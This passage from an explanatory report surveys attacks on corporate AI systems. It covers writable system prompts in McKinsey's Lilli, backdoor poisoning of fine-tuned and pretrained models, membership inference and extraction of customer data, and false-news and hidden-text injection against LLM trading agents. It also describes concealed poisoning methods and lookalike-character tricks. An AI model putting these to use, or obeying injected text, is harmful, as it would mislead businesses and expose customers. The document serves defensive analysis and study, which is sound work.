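Sources also disagree on whether CodeWall had permission. Price argues that McKinsey's published policy on reporting flaws authorised the test, and Digital Health Insights describes the hack as part of McKinsey's disclosure programme. Kiledjian replies that nobody has shown the programme covered Lilli's live database.

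### Why write access to system prompts is worse

CodeWall reported finding 95 "configs", a group that includes system prompts and model settings, and said separately that the system prompts were in the database its agent could write to. Several outlets turned this into a more definite claim that it had found 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall did not claim to have changed any. Some write access is plausible because the faulty address was meant for saving searches. Write access to the prompts would depend on the permissions McKinsey had given that part of the software, which neither side has published.

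Read access to system prompts mainly helps an attacker practise on a copy of the assistant, as with the prompts that leaked from website chatbots. Write access lets him replace the model's instructions, so he doesn't have to trick it into ignoring them. A rewritten system prompt also affects every employee who uses the assistant, whereas a visitor who forges a system message in a chatbot plugin affects only his own conversation. CodeWall says Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, so a change to all its system prompts that went unnoticed for a week could have influenced over 100,000 answers.

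The harm could also be hard to notice, because consultants would have little reason to doubt their own firm's assistant. An attacker could tell it to favour one supplier in its recommendations, understate a risk or copy confidential details into text that consultants send to clients. But a rewritten prompt can't give the model a tool it lacks or override authorisation checks in ordinary code.

CodeWall wrote that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute because a database can log changes and a company can keep old versions. The simplest protection is to let the public-facing software read prompts but not change them. A company can also keep a fingerprint of each approved prompt in a separate system. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the prompt's text. Before a conversation starts, ordinary code recalculates it and blocks the prompt if the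 result doesn't match. An attacker would then have to break into both systems to get an altered prompt used.

SRLabs found faults as basic as Lilli's when it tested another AI agent. An interface that required no login revealed the system prompt and the administrator's easily guessed password.

### What chat logs contain and how long companies keep them

Chat logs are valuable to thieves because people write freely in chats. Users could type anything into the text boxes, so Cloudflare's support cases came to hold keys and Lilli's history came to hold merger plans, although neither was designed to store them. Cloudflare found its 104 tokens with software that searches for patterns typical of keys. A company could run similar software on each incoming message and remove any keys before storing the text. This works less well for merger plans, which have no fixed pattern.

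Neither Paradox nor McKinsey has said how long it kept conversations. Paradox (2019) announced McHire's launch on 30 September 2019, 69 months before the researchers got in. AI Magazine (2025) quotes Carroll as telling WIRED that they could reach almost every application made to McDonald's "going back years". McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, so it had run for at most 38 months. At 500,000 prompts a month with one reply each, that makes 38 million messages, fewer than the 46.5 million CodeWall reported. The monthly figure is only a minimum and the total may include other kinds of message, but McKinsey seems to have deleted little or nothing.

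Deleting old conversations limits how much data can be stolen, even when every other defence fails. Employers often have to keep applications for a while in case a rejected applicant complains. If McHire had deleted each record after a year, and its 64 million records had arrived evenly over the 69 months, about 11 million would have remained when the researchers logged in.

Security staff have good reason to want long records, mainly of who opened what and when. Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft from its records of the thieves' logins and requests, without needing years of customers' messages. A company can therefore keep access logs for longer than the conversations themselves. It also has to delete conversations everywhere they are stored, including the supplier's systems and its own sales software. Deletion may come too late if someone has already trained a model on the conversations.

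Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* criticises the storage of sensitive conversations in plain text. Encrypting the database files would not have stopped CodeWall's method, because the database would still have returned readable text to any query it accepted. The application would have to encrypt each message before storing it and keep the key elsewhere, which makes old conversations harder to search.

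### What a buyer should ask

A company can use the faults in these cases to draw up questions for any chatbot supplier, or for its own developers if, like McKinsey, it builds the assistant itself. These questions belong in the risk assessment before launch.

| Question | A useful answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What can your token read or change in our systems? | Only the records the chatbot needs, under limits we can set | Drift's token opened Cloudflare's support cases |
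| Where can someone use the token from? | A short list of addresses that our systems can enforce | The thieves used other addresses |
| Do you check every record against the person requesting it? | Yes, and testers have tried to cross from one customer's account to another's | McHire checked only the login |
| Do test accounts and contractors follow your normal login rules? | Yes, and unused accounts close automatically | Paradox's test account sat idle for years |
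| Who can change the system prompt? | Named staff, with old versions kept and an alert for each change | Lilli's prompts were reportedly writable |
| How long do you keep conversations? | A period we choose, with a deadline for deleting backups | Old records increase the loss |
| How soon will you tell us about a break-in? | Within a fixed number of hours, even if our own losses are uncertain | Cloudflare heard three days after Salesloft had cancelled the tokens |

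A buyer should also ask which other companies will receive the data. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new subcontractors for services that include Drift. One of the three, Ada, is also a chatbot company. Attackers could steal conversations from any company that handles them, so each new subcontractor adds to the risk.

Certificates and assurances that a supplier tests its security are a poor substitute for these answers. Krebs on Security notes that Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed two well-known security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Paradox explained that at the time it had not held its contractors to the same standards as its own staff. Its later penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, missed the McHire flaw. Price says McKinsey's scanners and outside testers missed the flaw in Lilli for more than two years.

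A buyer can check some of the supplier's answers itself. With the supplier's permission, an employee can open two test accounts, log in to one and request a record that belongs to the other. This test takes a few minutes and would have exposed the fault in McHire. The buyer's administrator can also look up what the chatbot's token is allowed to do. A small shop may be unable to change a supplier's contract, but it can refuse to connect the chatbot to its customer records.

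## Models trained on customer text: planted errors and recovered records

A company that has collected years of reviews, complaints or chats can train its own sentiment-analysis model on them. It usually starts with a language model that a supplier has already trained on a huge body of public text (pretraining), then trains it further on its customers' messages (fine-tuning).

When a company fine-tunes a model on customers' text, an attacker may plant messages that train the model to make an error the attacker has chosen. The model may also retain details of real customers, which an outsider can recover by questioning it even if the company has deleted the chat logs.

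### How planted examples create a trigger

Suppose an online marketplace trains its model on product reviews and uses the star ratings as labels. It then uses the model to decide which complaints its staff read first. A seller whose heaters sometimes catch fire posts 50 reviews from throwaway accounts. Each review names his brand and complains about the heater, but gives it five stars.

During training, software compares the model's prediction for each review with the label and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. All 50 planted reviews contain the brand name and few others do, so the model can reduce its error by treating the name as strong evidence of praise. It can't learn from them that complaints in general are positive, because thousands of honest reviews label complaints as negative. The name becomes a trigger, a phrase that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label.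 Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. When a customer later names the brand in a complaint that her heater caught fire, the model scores the complaint as praise and it goes to the back of the queue.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. If the marketplace tests the model on 5,000 other reviews and ten of them name the brand, misclassifying all ten lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

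The seller could choose the labels because they came from customers. If staff had labelled the reviews, they would have marked his complaints as negative. But many companies train on what users click or flag. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) mentions crude poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot.

To measure how few examples an attacker needs, Wallace and colleagues added 50 planted examples to the 67,439 in a standard sentiment dataset and fine-tuned a model on the result. They then put the trigger into 100 negative sentences. When the planted examples contained the trigger, the model classified every sentence as positive for all three triggers they tried. Its ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

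They also tested a concealed version, in which a program replaced words in the planted examples until none of the trigger's words remained, while keeping the effect on the model as strong as possible. A search of the training data for the trigger would then find nothing. For one trigger, the title of a James Bond film, the attack still succeeded 49% of the time with 50 concealed examples.

None of the three defences the researchers tried was both easy to use and reliable. Stopping the training early helped, because the model learned the trigger more slowly than its ordinary task, but a company that doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop. Checking the oddest-sounding sentences first found only 18 of the 50 planted examples in the first 622 sentences. A third method found 42 after 1,555 sentences, more than a fifth of those to be checked, but it works only if the company already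 knows the trigger.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the concealed attack required some knowledge of the victim's data and type of model, but the same kind of attack still appears in newer research. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a mental-health classifier whose trigger is the name of an invented social media app. The classifier labelled users who mentioned the app "psychologically healthy" when it should have recognised social media addiction. As with the heaters, the victims set off the trigger themselves by describing their problem.

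### Do 250 documents really suffice?

Attackers can also poison the general model before a company fine-tunes it. Researchers used to assume that this required a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for a large model. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The larger models received more clean text, in proportion to their size.

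Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a string of random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers also ran fine-tuning tests, which are closer to the marketplace's situation. They taught a finished model to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so a company can't rely on a large data set for protection.

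The figure of 250 applies only to a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study doesn't prove that so few documents could make a much larger model steal data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. Getting text in is easier at a marketplace, where anyone with an account can post a review.

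Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where a trigger was supposed to make a model run an attacker's command. They planted documents in the pretraining text of a model with 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train it to operate a computer. With about 500,000 planted documents, the attack worked on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, it worked on only 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run and counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

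But Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor survived all the later clean training. Souly and colleagues had left open whether it would. A trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computers worked on 93% of prompts at the higher dose. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a company that buys a general model can't rule out a backdoor by checking its performance.

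### When clean data strengthens the attack

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to training data can strengthen the effect of planted ones. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". The rate rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data.

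In the planted pictures, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so either could be the reason for the label "7". The clean pictures have the same digits without the patch, labelled correctly, so the classifier learns to link the patch to the "7" label.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models, though not in a sentiment-analysis model. The attack still needed a minimum number of planted examples. A company that buys reviews from several suppliers might train a trial model on each batch and find nothing wrong, but one of those batches could still create a trigger once the company combines them. The company therefore also has to test the model trained on all the data.

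### Getting names back out

Besides poisoning a model, outsiders may be able to extract customers' data from it, because language models memorise some of their training text. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) distinguishes two ways of exploiting this: extraction, which recovers the text itself, and membership inference, which only establishes whether a particular record was in the training data.

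Researchers usually test extraction by giving the model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) explains. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a test on models fine-tuned with emails from the energy company Enron. The models received the text before a phone number, and the attack succeeded only if they reproduced every digit.

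A conventional classifier can't leak text this way because it returns only scores. A language model fine-tuned to classify messages can still write sentences, so it can leak text unless the company's software blocks everything except the label.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied names that appeared in the training texts but were irrelevant to the task. One task was to sort synthetic financial texts into 52 categories, much as a bank sorts its messages. They published more detailed counts for a model trained on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. They assumed an attacker who had an anonymised copy of the records and could prompt the model with the text just before a missing name.

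When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, the fine-tuned model completed names correctly 91 times, compared with 25 for the same model before fine-tuning. The comparison is needed because a model can guess a common surname without having seen the patient's record. Each model recovered only 15 different names, and only one without the first letter. The test shows that fine-tuning increased the leak, but it doesn't show that an attacker could obtain the hospital's patient list. Szep and colleagues consider their method an approximate lower bound, since more sophisticated prompts may recover more.

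### Was this letter in the training data?

Suppose Ben finds a draft letter from his neighbour Anna to a debt advice service. If he establishes that the service trained its model on the letter, he learns that she sent it. Companies can use the same test on their own models to measure how much the models have memorised.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the general model it came from. Their program looks at the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next token is wrong. If the text was in the training data, the correct token has often still become more likely than it was before fine-tuning. The program adds up all the increases (P) and all the decreases (N), measured on a logarithmic scale, and calculates

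score = P / N.

If the increases add up to 6 and the decreases to 2, the score is 3. The tester flags every text whose score is above a chosen threshold.

Two rates measure how well the test works: the true-positive rate, which is the share of training texts it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of other texts it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold increases both.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and small model, on encyclopedia articles and then tested it. They identified 66.3% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at a rate of 0.1%. The table applies these rates to two groups of people. One has equal numbers of customers and outsiders, the same balance as in the researchers' test, and the other is a hypothetical group in which one person in a hundred is a customer.

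| Group tested | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 customers and 10,000 others | 1% | 6,630 | 100 | 98.5% | 82.7% |
| 10,000 customers and 10,000 others | 0.1% | 1,400 | 10 | 99.3% | 57.0% |
| 10,000 customers and 990,000 others | 1% | 6,630 | 9,900 | 40.1% | 98.7% |
| 10,000 customers and 990,000 others | 0.1% | 1,400 | 990 | 58.6% | 99.0% |

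Overall accuracy is misleading in both groups. In the second row, an attacker would have identified 1,400 customers and been almost certain of each one, but a supplier could present the model as safe because overall accuracy is 57%, little better than tossing a coin. The 99% accuracy in the last row sounds alarming, but a program that always answered "not a customer" would match it. A company should therefore ask for the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and consider how many of the people an attacker might test are really customers.

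It should also ask how recent the test is. On the same model and articles, the best earlier method identified only 17.5% of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, so an audit using it would have missed most of them.

Fine-tuned models are more exposed to membership inference than large general models, because a company trains on much less text and often repeats it several times. The training technique also matters a lot. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model, while a technique called LoRA, which takes less computation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition. With GPT-2 and a collection of news articles, switching to LoRA reduced the attack's true-positive rate from 82.6% to 1.5%, close to the 1% that guessing would achieve. With the larger Llama 2, the rate fell from 99.0% to 17.6%, but on a different news collection it was still 46.7%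 with LoRA. LoRA reduces the risk but isn't enough on its own. Szep and colleagues' models also used a form of LoRA.

The attacker needs the probability that the model gives each token. A service that returns only "urgent" or "not urgent" doesn't reveal these probabilities, so companies should not publish detailed scores without a reason.

### What the remedies cost

The cheapest protection against poisoning is to control where the training data comes from. The marketplace can record which account each review came from, limit how many reviews new accounts contribute, and have staff label a sample. The limit should be an absolute number, because a few dozen planted examples can be enough to poison a model, however large the data set is. After training, staff can compare the model's scores with their own for each brand. They would catch the heater seller this way, but would miss a trigger they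 didn't think to check.

Outside data needs the same care, even if it looks official. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines how an attacker could poison a sentiment model by planting examples in a published benchmark, a standard test set. Developers who train on the benchmark to improve their score would also train on the planted examples.

Removing duplicates and identifiers also takes fairly little effort, because software can do most of the work. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that earlier research found removing duplicates can greatly reduce extraction, while removing identifiers reduces leaks but may not end them. Names are particularly hard to remove because they follow no fixed pattern. Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could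 extract it. The findings on repetition may be compatible, since removing duplicates deletes repeated passages, but a name can appear in many different letters.

Differential privacy costs more but comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

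P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. To provide this protection, the training software caps each record's influence and adds random noise to every model update.

The definition also limits membership inference. An attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most about 0.74% of the training texts, whereas Ilić and colleagues found 14.0% in an unprotected model. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may fall well short of the theoretical maximum. A supplier's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the supplier also states ε. The usual guarantee protects a record rather than a person, so if a customer wrote five letters and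 each has ε = 2, the customer gets roughly the protection of ε = 10.

Szep and colleagues tested differential privacy with values of ε from 2 to 8. On the hospital records, it reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the best result of the four methods they compared. But it often needed longer training, and results varied considerably from run to run. Training a finished model to withhold names took less computation and gave more consistent results, though it offers no privacy guarantee.

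A company can also choose not to train on customers' text. The model then has none of their records to leak, and planted reviews can't change it. It will be less accurate, though, by an amount that depends on the task. In Szep and colleagues' hospital test, fine-tuning raised the quality score of the follow-up plans from 0.52 to 0.71, a large gain to give up. Sentiment analysis is a more common task, and general models may already handle it well. The marketplace can find out by having staff label a few hundred messages and comparing an off-the-shelf model's answers with theirs. If the model is accurate enough, the marketplace can skip the other privacy measures. The supplier's model may still contain a backdoor, and a general language model may still follow instructions hidden in a complaint.

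## Trading systems that act on the sentiment of news

On 23 April 2013, hackers known as the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value, according to Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). The hackers had put the false report where traders and their software looked for news, without breaking into any trading system.

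Some trading systems now use language models to score news reports. An attacker doesn't need to poison the training data of such a system if they can get a false headline into its news feed, an attack called information injection. The false text contains no instructions for the model, which acts on it because it is designed to act on news.

### From a headline to an order

The simplest system needs only one prompt, such as the one in the appendix of *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025). In it, the user gives a model a headline and asks whether the news is good or bad for the share price, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user adds that they will buy or sell accordingly.

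Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a fuller system that trades the shares of ten large US companies. A language model first works out which company a headline concerns. A sentiment-analysis model then scores the headline from −1 to 1. The software averages each company's scores for the day, then averages the last seven days. Another model predicts the next day's share price from past prices, and the software combines the two signals:

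combined score = w₁ × predicted price change + w₂ × average sentiment

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the combined score is above a threshold, the system buys when the market next opens. If the score is below the negative of that threshold, the system sells borrowed shares, which is a bet that their price will fall. Otherwise it does nothing.

Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.03. The price model predicts a rise of 1% and the average sentiment is 0.4, so the combined score is 0.009 + 0.04 = 0.049 and the system buys. Now suppose an attacker changes one day's sentiment from 0.6 to −0.9. The seven-day average falls by about 0.21, the combined score drops to 0.028, and the system doesn't buy. One day's headlines can change a decision near the threshold even though they make up only a seventh of the average.

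Sentiment alone is a weak basis for trading. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) points out that the same news can raise or lower prices depending on what investors already expected. It also finds that most sentiment systems don't account for the quality of the source.

Repeated coverage can also distort the sentiment score, because one event may produce dozens of similar articles. In *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) therefore group similar articles from the past 30 days and score only one from each group. This would also stop an attacker from increasing a story's effect on the score by posting it many times, though a false story could still count once.

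Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 finance professionals to a survey, and 27 replied. About 70% of those who replied said their industry used AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading at least somewhat commonly. People who work with such systems were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower.

### Headlines altered where people can't see it

Rizvani and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker alters the headlines about one company on one day. They used two methods that change the headlines without making them look different to a person.

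In the first method, they replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. A computer stores these as different characters, so the system no longer recognised the company and ignored the news. With FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, this happened to 99.1% of the altered headlines. In the second method, they added bad news to a part of the headline's HTML that browsers don't display. This reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines.

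The researchers simulated trading with $1 million over 14 months and repeated the simulation for each company and each day with news. Without an attack, the system returned 19.2%. The Cyrillic letters lowered the return by 3.67 percentage points on average, or $36,700, and the hidden text lowered it by 3.18 points.

The paper's best-known figure, a loss of up to 17.7 percentage points, comes from the worst case, in which altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 would have cut the return to 1.5%. The abstract describes this as a loss of annual return, although the test covered 14 months. An attacker couldn't have known in advance which day to choose. When the researchers altered the letters in Nvidia headlines from 29 February, the system earned 4.6 percentage points more than without the attack.

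One day's change can have such a large effect because each trade changes how much cash is available for later ones. The Cyrillic letters only made one company's news disappear for a day, and an ordinary fault in the news feed could do the same. A strategy that loses an average of 3.67 points from this is fragile even without an attacker, so the loss is partly due to the simulated strategy.

The abstract mentions nine sentiment models, but the results list ten. The table shows results for four of them under the Cyrillic-letter attack. The last column gives the average size of the change in return, whether up or down.

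| Model | Return without an attack | Headlines matched to the right company, before and after | Average change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% → 11.2% | 3.9 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% → 0.9% | 4.5 points |
| O3 | 16.8% | 96.7% → 88.4% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% → 50.0% | 2.0 points |

O3, a general OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, often recognised the Cyrillic letters and corrected them. But it earned 2.7 points less than FinLLaMA when nobody attacked, so a firm that chose it only for this protection would give up a lot of its return. Cleaning the text first costs less. The researchers wrote a program that changes the Cyrillic letters back. It defeated this attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

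Cleaning works less well against tricks the programmer didn't expect. For example, an attacker can replace a lowercase "l" with a vertical bar, and a program that changes every bar back would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators. A program that removes text marked as invisible may miss text in font size zero. None of the four popular web-scraping libraries the researchers checked corrects lookalike letters by default, and only one removes hidden text. In *TinyAttack* (2026), unusual character styles lowered the performance of commercial models from Google and OpenAI by 6% to 88.5%, so newer models still need cleaned text.

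Cleaning the text can't help if the attacker uses normal letters and visible words. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reworded financial text so that it still read naturally but misled models such as FinBERT. They succeeded in 93.4% of attempts.

### A false post that anyone can read

To alter a headline, an attacker has to write it or tamper with it on its way to the trading system. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post on public channels, such as X or an investor forum. Their attacker doesn't know the system's model or prompt and has no money to trade with.

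The researchers targeted a trading agent, a program in which a language model makes the trading decision itself. The program gives GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, recent prices, technical indicators and news about a company. The model outputs buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The researchers recorded about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, using historical prices and a simulated account.

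For a false text A, a stock t and a trading mode μ (such as cautious or aggressive), they define the attack success rate as

ASR(A, t, μ) = (1/R) × Σ 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀], summed over r = 1 to R.

Here d₀ is the agent's decision without the false text, dᵣ is its decision in the r-th attacked run, and R is the number of runs, ten in the main test. The term 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀] is 1 if the action or the number of shares differs, and 0 otherwise. If the agent would normally hold but sells in six of ten attacked runs, the success rate is 60%.

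The table compares five kinds of false information with injected instructions, such as commands to ignore the earlier prompt.

| Text added to the news | Attempts that changed the decision |
|---|---|
| A false hard fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| False agreement between several sources | 62% |
| Selected evidence | 53% |
| A claimed change in investors' mood | 51% |
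| All false information | 62% |
| Injected instructions | 14% |

The 14% success rate probably understates what prompt injection can do. A quarter of these attempts tried to misuse tools, but the agent has none, and without them the rate is 16%. The others were mostly undisguised commands, which Ye and colleagues found succeed much less often than disguised ones. The two groups also overlap, because the "selected evidence" texts included an instruction to decide on the chosen figures alone. Still, the test shows that an agent can resist injected commands but act on false news, a weakness that a firm would miss if it tested only for prompt injection.

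Some of the 62% may come from adding any text at all. Wang and Saxena reran the agent 150 times without added text and no decision changed, but they didn't try adding a harmless paragraph. Lu and Zhang ran such a control in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), using small models that forecast events from news. Among forecasts that started below 50%, 30% rose above it after five neutral articles were added, compared with 74% after five false ones.

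Specific claims worked best. In a separate test of 22 kinds of event, false news about regulators changed 67% of decisions on average, compared with 26% for vague claims about the market's mood. Two false reports of about 30 words worked in every run on all 15 stocks. One said that a chief executive had been arrested, and the other that a finance chief had resigned after admitting that revenue was inflated.

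The success of an attack also depended heavily on what the agent already planned to do. A fake panel of indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was going to hold, but 12% when it was going to buy, because the real indicators in the same prompt already supported the purchase. The agent did not check whether news was true, but it mostly ignored reports that named the wrong company, and attacks using those reports succeeded only 7% of the time.

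### Words that make a report believable

Wang and Saxena changed the wording of the arrest report to find out why it worked. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0% when they removed either the source or the words that made it sound urgent. Labeling the report as unconfirmed lowered success by 60 to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, with only five trials of each wording on one stock. The claim also changed slightly between wordings, because the phrases counted as sources included "federal investigators" and "trading halt". An arrest that involves federal investigators or stops trading is worse news for shareholders than an arrest alone.

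Lu and Zhang found that false articles shifted their models' forecasts by the same amount whether the publisher's label named a major news agency or an obscure website. Their results may differ from Wang and Saxena's because Wang and Saxena changed words in the report itself, while Lu and Zhang changed a separate label. The two studies also used different models and tasks. An attacker can type a false source in either the report or the label, so including the source made neither system safer.

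In a test with three stocks, the success rate remained at 100% when the researchers added 240 other headlines alongside the false report, but these were all general market commentary. In practice, the company would probably deny the arrest within hours, and the study doesn't test how the agent reacts to a denial.

### Larger models and teams of models

A larger model helped against false text that contradicted something else in the prompt. GPT-4o ignored every fake panel of indicators and every false claim that several sources agreed. It still acted on false claims of hard fact in 93% of attempts, because nothing in the prompt contradicted them.

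GPT-5, a reasoning model like O3, did no better overall than GPT-4o (45% compared with 44%). It resisted false facts better (43%) but accepted fake indicators in 60% of attempts. GPT-5 was a year old when the study appeared, so newer models may do better, but no model can tell from a plausible report alone whether a recent event, such as an arrest, took place.

In most of the tests, a label identified the false text as adversarial, which distorted some of the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all the labelled posts, but 46% of them changed its decision when the researchers presented them as ordinary headlines. In the same test, ordinary-looking false headlines changed 60 to 72% of the decisions of three other models.

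Wang and Saxena also tested dividing the decision among several copies of the model, using eight stocks. In this test, a single agent changed its decision in 75% of attacks. When three analysts debated the news for two rounds and a trader read the discussion, the success rate was 74%, because the analysts repeated the false report to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion. When the analysts instead reported separately to an aggregator, which compared their views and gave the trader a summary, the success rate fell to 9%.

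The 9% may make the aggregator look better than it is. The ordinary news in the test led to a trade in only one of the eight stocks, so the test doesn't show how the aggregator would respond to a genuine report of an arrest. Its analysts all had the same feed and would have had no more evidence for a true report than for the false one. Some of the protection may come from a tendency not to trade on sudden news, whether true or false.

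### What this means for a real firm

In a simulation of two months' trading, the agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Each false piece of good news made it commit about $16,000 of that $20,000. An outsider could therefore direct most of the agent's available money, but the owner's gain or loss depended on how prices moved after the trades. A single false post hardly affected the final balance. When the researchers repeated the false good news throughout the two months, the account ended up $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because of one stock. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off.

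The success rate has the same limitation, since it counts any changed decision, including one that makes money. In the test of 22 events, though, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted.

The agent is about 130 lines of code and makes one model call per decision. Wang and Saxena consider this realistic for private investors, who need something fast and cheap. They note that Robinhood now lets customers connect AI agents that trade for them, and that two other brokers now do the same. A bank's trading desk is probably harder to reach with a public post. In Rizvani and colleagues' survey, 16 of the 27 professionals said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare their news. If a system gets all its news from such a provider, a public post affects it only when the provider passes the post on.

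A firm's own trading rules also affect how vulnerable its agent is. Attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent was set to trade aggressively, but 28% of the time when it was set to trade cautiously. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news badly hurt the results of a flexible agent, while an agent that followed a fixed procedure kept stable returns. The second agent's decisions still relied on the false stories, and only its fixed procedure limited the damage.

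Nobody has measured what such an attack would do to the market. Wang and Saxena warn that many agents with the same news feed could trade in the same direction at once. If each agent placed $16,000 of orders, it would take 62,500 agents to reach $1 billion, and the researchers don't know how many exist. Their results also show that agents with different settings and holdings would react differently. The fall in 2013 shows that one false post can move prices, but not how large the effect would be today.

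An earlier IBM Research paper, *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, describes altered tweets that cost a simulated portfolio $3,200, but the researchers said real traders probably didn't use the academic models they had attacked. All of these studies are laboratory tests, the weakest of the three grades of evidence, and none documents a criminal attack on a language-model trading system.

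### Why a filter can't recognise a good fake

Suppose two posts report in identical words that police have arrested a company's chief executive, but only one is true. A filter that examines only the text gets the same input both times, so if it blocks the false post, it also blocks the true one.

Fake reports are rarely identical to genuine news, but a careful attacker can make the difference small. Suppose a year's news contains 1,000 genuine reports and 10 fakes that name sources and sound urgent. A filter that blocks 90% of reports in this style would stop nine fakes and 900 genuine reports. The blocked genuine reports would include the news most worth trading on, because it is also written in this style.

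Lu and Zhang tested a filter that removes articles with unusually predictable wording, which is typical of text from a language model. It caught all their false articles but also removed 5% of genuine ones. When they made the generated wording less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of the false articles, and those that got through still changed most of the forecasts.

### What each safeguard costs when the news is true

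A firm therefore needs information from outside the text, or a limit on what one report can make the system do. Either one reduces profit when the news is true. Suppose an agent with $20,000 would put $16,000 into a company after a true report of a takeover. The share price rises 4% in the first ten minutes and 6% by the end of the day, so buying at once earns $960. The table shows how much of this profit the agent would give up.

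| Safeguard | What can still get through | Profit given up on the true report |
|---|---|---|
| Source verification: wait for a company filing, which arrives at the end of the day | A false statement by the company itself | $960 |
| Cross-checking: wait for a second independent outlet, which takes ten minutes | A fake that both outlets repeat | About $650 |
| Delay: wait ten minutes, then buy | A fake that nobody has denied by then | About $650 |
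| Position limit: spend at most $2,000 on the report | Every fake, but with small orders | $840 |

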